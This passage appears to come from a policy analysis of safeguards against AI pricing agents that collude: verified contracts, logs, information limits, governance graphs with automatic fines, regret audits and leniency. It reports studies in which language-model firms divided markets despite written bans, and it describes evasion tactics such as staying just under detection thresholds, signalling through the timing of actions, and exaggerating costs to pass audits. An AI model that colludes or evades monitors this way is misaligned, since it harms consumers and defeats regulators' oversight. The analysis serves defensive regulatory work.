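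The parties could do some of the checking themselves. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) mentions a rule under which a regulator defines forbidden properties in formal logic and sellers must prove that their algorithms lack them. A device like Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock could check such proofs before accepting a contract. But a proof would rule out only the properties the regulator had defined, so a definition that covered only minimum prices would still allow the quality fund.

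Device makers know the software best, but if they wrote that definition, they would have a reason to favor cartels, which can be high-paying customers. An association of large firms might forbid whatever its smaller rivals needed. Harrington thinks the US Federal Trade Commission could be the best-qualified agency to take on collusive algorithms because of its experience with online markets. Idowu and colleagues recommend keeping the people who run a system away from the rules for detecting collusion in it. Together these points favor having a public authority write the rule and independent testers try to get disguised price floors past it.

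### Records and information

The device could also keep records for an authority. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging agents' messages, actions such as prices and bids, and use of shared memory. For a binding contract, the most useful records would be the full terms, the parties' legal names and the attestation showing which program each party ran. The device could encrypt these records and release them under a court order, so an honest firm wouldn't have to publish its contracts.

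Records alone don't show whether a contract is harmful, and an authority could receive more of them than it can review. Firms could also make the incriminating part of a deal outside the device, where it isn't recorded. They could avoid any other limit on the device the same way, since anyone can write a smart contract on a public blockchain without permission. Limits would work best if firms had a reason to use an approved device, such as a marketplace or insurer requiring it. Authorities could then treat competitors' use of an unapproved device as a reason to investigate.

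Another approach is to limit what agents learn about each other. In 2016 the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI agents, such as restricting messages to what a task requires, delaying market data, and changing pseudonyms so that agents can't form stable partnerships.

This could stop the five sellers' price block from switching on, because no seller could confirm that the others had installed it. The restriction would have to cover zero-knowledge proofs as well as code. The supplier and its customer, in contrast, need to share only quantities, dates and proof of payment.

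Limiting what agents can learn about each other especially hinders competitors that want to cooperate lawfully, because they often need to verify each other's software. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, cooperation appeared abruptly once transparency passed a threshold, so a modest limit might change nothing or end cooperation altogether. Agents might also evade the limit by hiding signals in the timing or order of their actions.

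### Public rules with automatic penalties

*Institutional AI* tested a safeguard that monitors the market instead of the agents. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce, a setting in which earlier agents had divided the market between them. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, paired with copies of themselves and with each other. Each of three conditions had 90 runs.

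In one condition the agents had no rules against collusion, and in another their instructions banned colluding and dividing markets. A third condition used a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm can be in and what moves it from one to another. A firm in good standing could receive a warning, then fines, and finally a suspension, and it could later regain good standing. A program checked production figures against fixed thresholds and imposed the penalties. Fines started at 35 percent of a round's profit and rose to 100 percent. A log that nobody could alter recorded every step.

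The researchers scored each run from 0, for no sign of market division, to 4, for severe division:

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, and markets run entirely by GPT-5 Mini scored worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). The governance graph lowered the score in all six combinations of models.

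The result is encouraging, but the score probably overstates it. The score measured how far firms specialized and how concentrated sales were, and the program penalized firms for the same two things, so agents could improve their score by staying just under the thresholds. The agents also didn't simply stop colluding, since 81 of the 90 runs led to at least one penalty and the program imposed 427 fines in all. Riemer and colleagues note that profits remained above the competitive level.

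*Institutional AI* gives a simple condition for penalties to deter collusion:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Each of the five sellers gains 20 per period, so if the program catches collusion half the time, the penalty must be at least 40 for each period of collusion.

Small fines may explain why a similar idea had little effect in Riemer and colleagues' pricing market. Another language model set the fines there, usually at a few percent of profits, and the sellers' share of the monopoly gain fell only from 44 to 39 percent.

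Garra tried a penalty that grew with the accumulated overcharge. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula, yet their average price fell to 1.51, close to the competitive level. Garra also added a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47. This brought the average price down to 1.33, below the new competitive price of 1.38. But adding a seller increases competition anyway, and an authority would have to run or subsidize a real business to add one. Both results come from one model and seven runs per condition.

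Penalties of this kind predate language models. In a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues, which Idowu and colleagues describe, Q-learning platforms lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion almost disappeared when the penalty was large. But the penalty was part of the learning rule, and a competition authority rarely controls how a firm trains its software.

None of these systems would interfere much with a delivery contract, because they respond to prices and output. They could still punish innocent firms. One of the governance graph's detectors looks for firms that change output in the same direction at the same time, which competitors also do when their costs rise together.

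### Auditing prices for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing each seller's data for the regret that no-swap-regret algorithms avoid. When the five sellers charge 20 instead of 19, each has a regret of 79 per period, far too high for a competitive seller. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) favors this approach partly because the authority needs only observable data, so firms can keep their code secret.

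The auditor has to estimate what a seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The 2024 method required the seller to have some chance of charging every possible price in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. A seller can then avoid some prices and still pass if its other data show that it gave up little by avoiding them. A seller whose software never lets it charge less than 20 would fail because it would have no such data.

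Quanta Magazine reports that Hartline would ban all pricing algorithms except those with no swap regret. The ban would also cover small shops whose algorithms simply price badly, so it would be easier to justify for large firms that can afford to collect the necessary data.

A seller can cheat the audit by exaggerating its costs. Hartline and colleagues found that simulated sellers with collusive prices could pass when the auditor allowed for costs far above the real ones. If one of the five sellers claimed a unit cost of 18.80 instead of 10, it would appear to earn 2.40 at a price of 20 and only 2.20 at 19, so it would seem to have no reason to regret charging 20. If the authority knew that costs couldn't exceed 12, it would calculate a profit of 16 at a price of 20 and 77 at 19, and the seller would fail. The audit can therefore work as a per se rule only where the authority knows roughly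 what the product costs.

Both disguised price floors rely on this weakness. The quality fund's fee raises each seller's apparent cost to 20, and the sales cap makes it look as if a lower price would win no extra sales. An auditor would have to disregard the fee and the cap because the sellers imposed them on themselves.

### Leniency for agents

Leniency could also apply to software. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs should escape penalties, with smaller benefits for later reports. They also propose agents whose main job is to look for collusion, and a bounty for any agent whose report proves correct.

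Under a 2023 proposal by Banerjee, if an agent cuts its price first and its rivals cut theirs to punish it, the authority makes up the agent's lost revenue. In theory the authority never has to pay, because the guarantee gives every agent an incentive to cut first and prices become competitive at once. A price block would defeat this scheme, because no agent could make the first cut.

Agents might also file false reports to hurt competitors, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards. Bounties would need to depend on evidence that an authority could check, such as a signed contract from the device's records. Relying on such evidence would also help when an agent had learned to keep prices high without any recognizable idea that it was colluding. The agent would have nothing to confess, but if its owner had installed a price block, the device's records would still contain the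 contract.

Agents are hard to reward or punish directly. A penalty can change what a learning algorithm does next, but a fully trained language model has no information about a fine unless someone puts it in the instructions. The owner can also copy, reset or replace the agent. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer that responds to a ban on one model by releasing a version with 1 percent of its parameters changed. They consider it an open question when a changed agent becomes a new one.

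The problem is much smaller if penalties and rewards go to the firm rather than the agent. A fined company still owes the money after it deletes its agent, and a bond it posted under its legal name stays forfeited. The authority has to show only which firm used the agent, although a firm might try to hide behind a shell company. It doesn't have to work out which of the model's weights caused the collusion, which Idowu and colleagues consider extraordinarily difficult.

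Immunity should therefore go to the firm whose agent reported, if the firm then cooperates with the investigation. If the developer got the immunity instead, the firm would still face the fine, so it would avoid buying agents that report. A developer that supplies several of the five sellers could also choose which customer to protect. The developer could still earn a bounty for building agents that report reliably.

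If sellers use the same model, their agents might all report collusion within the same second. This would help detection, but luck would decide which firm reported first and got the reduction in fines, so a firm that expected a tie would have less reason to let its agent report at all. An authority could solve this by sharing the reduction among firms whose agents report at nearly the same time.

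### A delivery contract and a price floor

The table applies each safeguard to the supplier's promise to deliver 100 parts, the five sellers' open price floor of 20, and the two disguised versions of it:

| Safeguard | Delivery contract | Open price floor | Sales cap or quality fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on listed algorithms | Allowed | Missed unless listed | Missed unless listed |
| Certification of the agent | Unaffected | Missed if the block is separate | Missed |
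| Warning to the agent | Usually unaffected | No effect on the block | No effect on the contract |
| Two-question screen | Passes at once | Held for review | Held for review |
| Records for an authority | Visible | Visible | Visible but harder to interpret |
| Limits on information | Passes with delivery data | Blocked if sellers can't verify it | Blocked if sellers can't verify it |
| Governance graph | Unaffected | Unreliable | Unreliable |
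| Regret audit | Unaffected | Caught if costs are known | Caught if the auditor disregards the fee or cap |
| Leniency | Nothing to report | Works if someone reports | Works if someone reports |

The governance graph does poorly here because its designers built it to detect a different kind of collusion. Its detectors for specialization and unusual concentration would find neither in five sellers that each sell two units at 20. Another detector flags firms whose output stays too similar, but five identical sellers competing at a price of 10 would also sell equal amounts. The graph would need a price detector, and the authority would again have to know the sellers' costs.

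The two-question screen and the regret audit complement each other. The screen works without cost data but covers only contracts that pass through an approved device. The audit would also catch sellers that made their agreement somewhere else, though it needs cost data to do so. The delivery contract passes both without delay. The rule for sharing computing capacity might not, because the screen could hold it for review along with the sales cap. If a review takes a month and the firms need the capacity tonight, they will lose a lawful agreement, so the authority would need to approve standard versions of such rules in advance.
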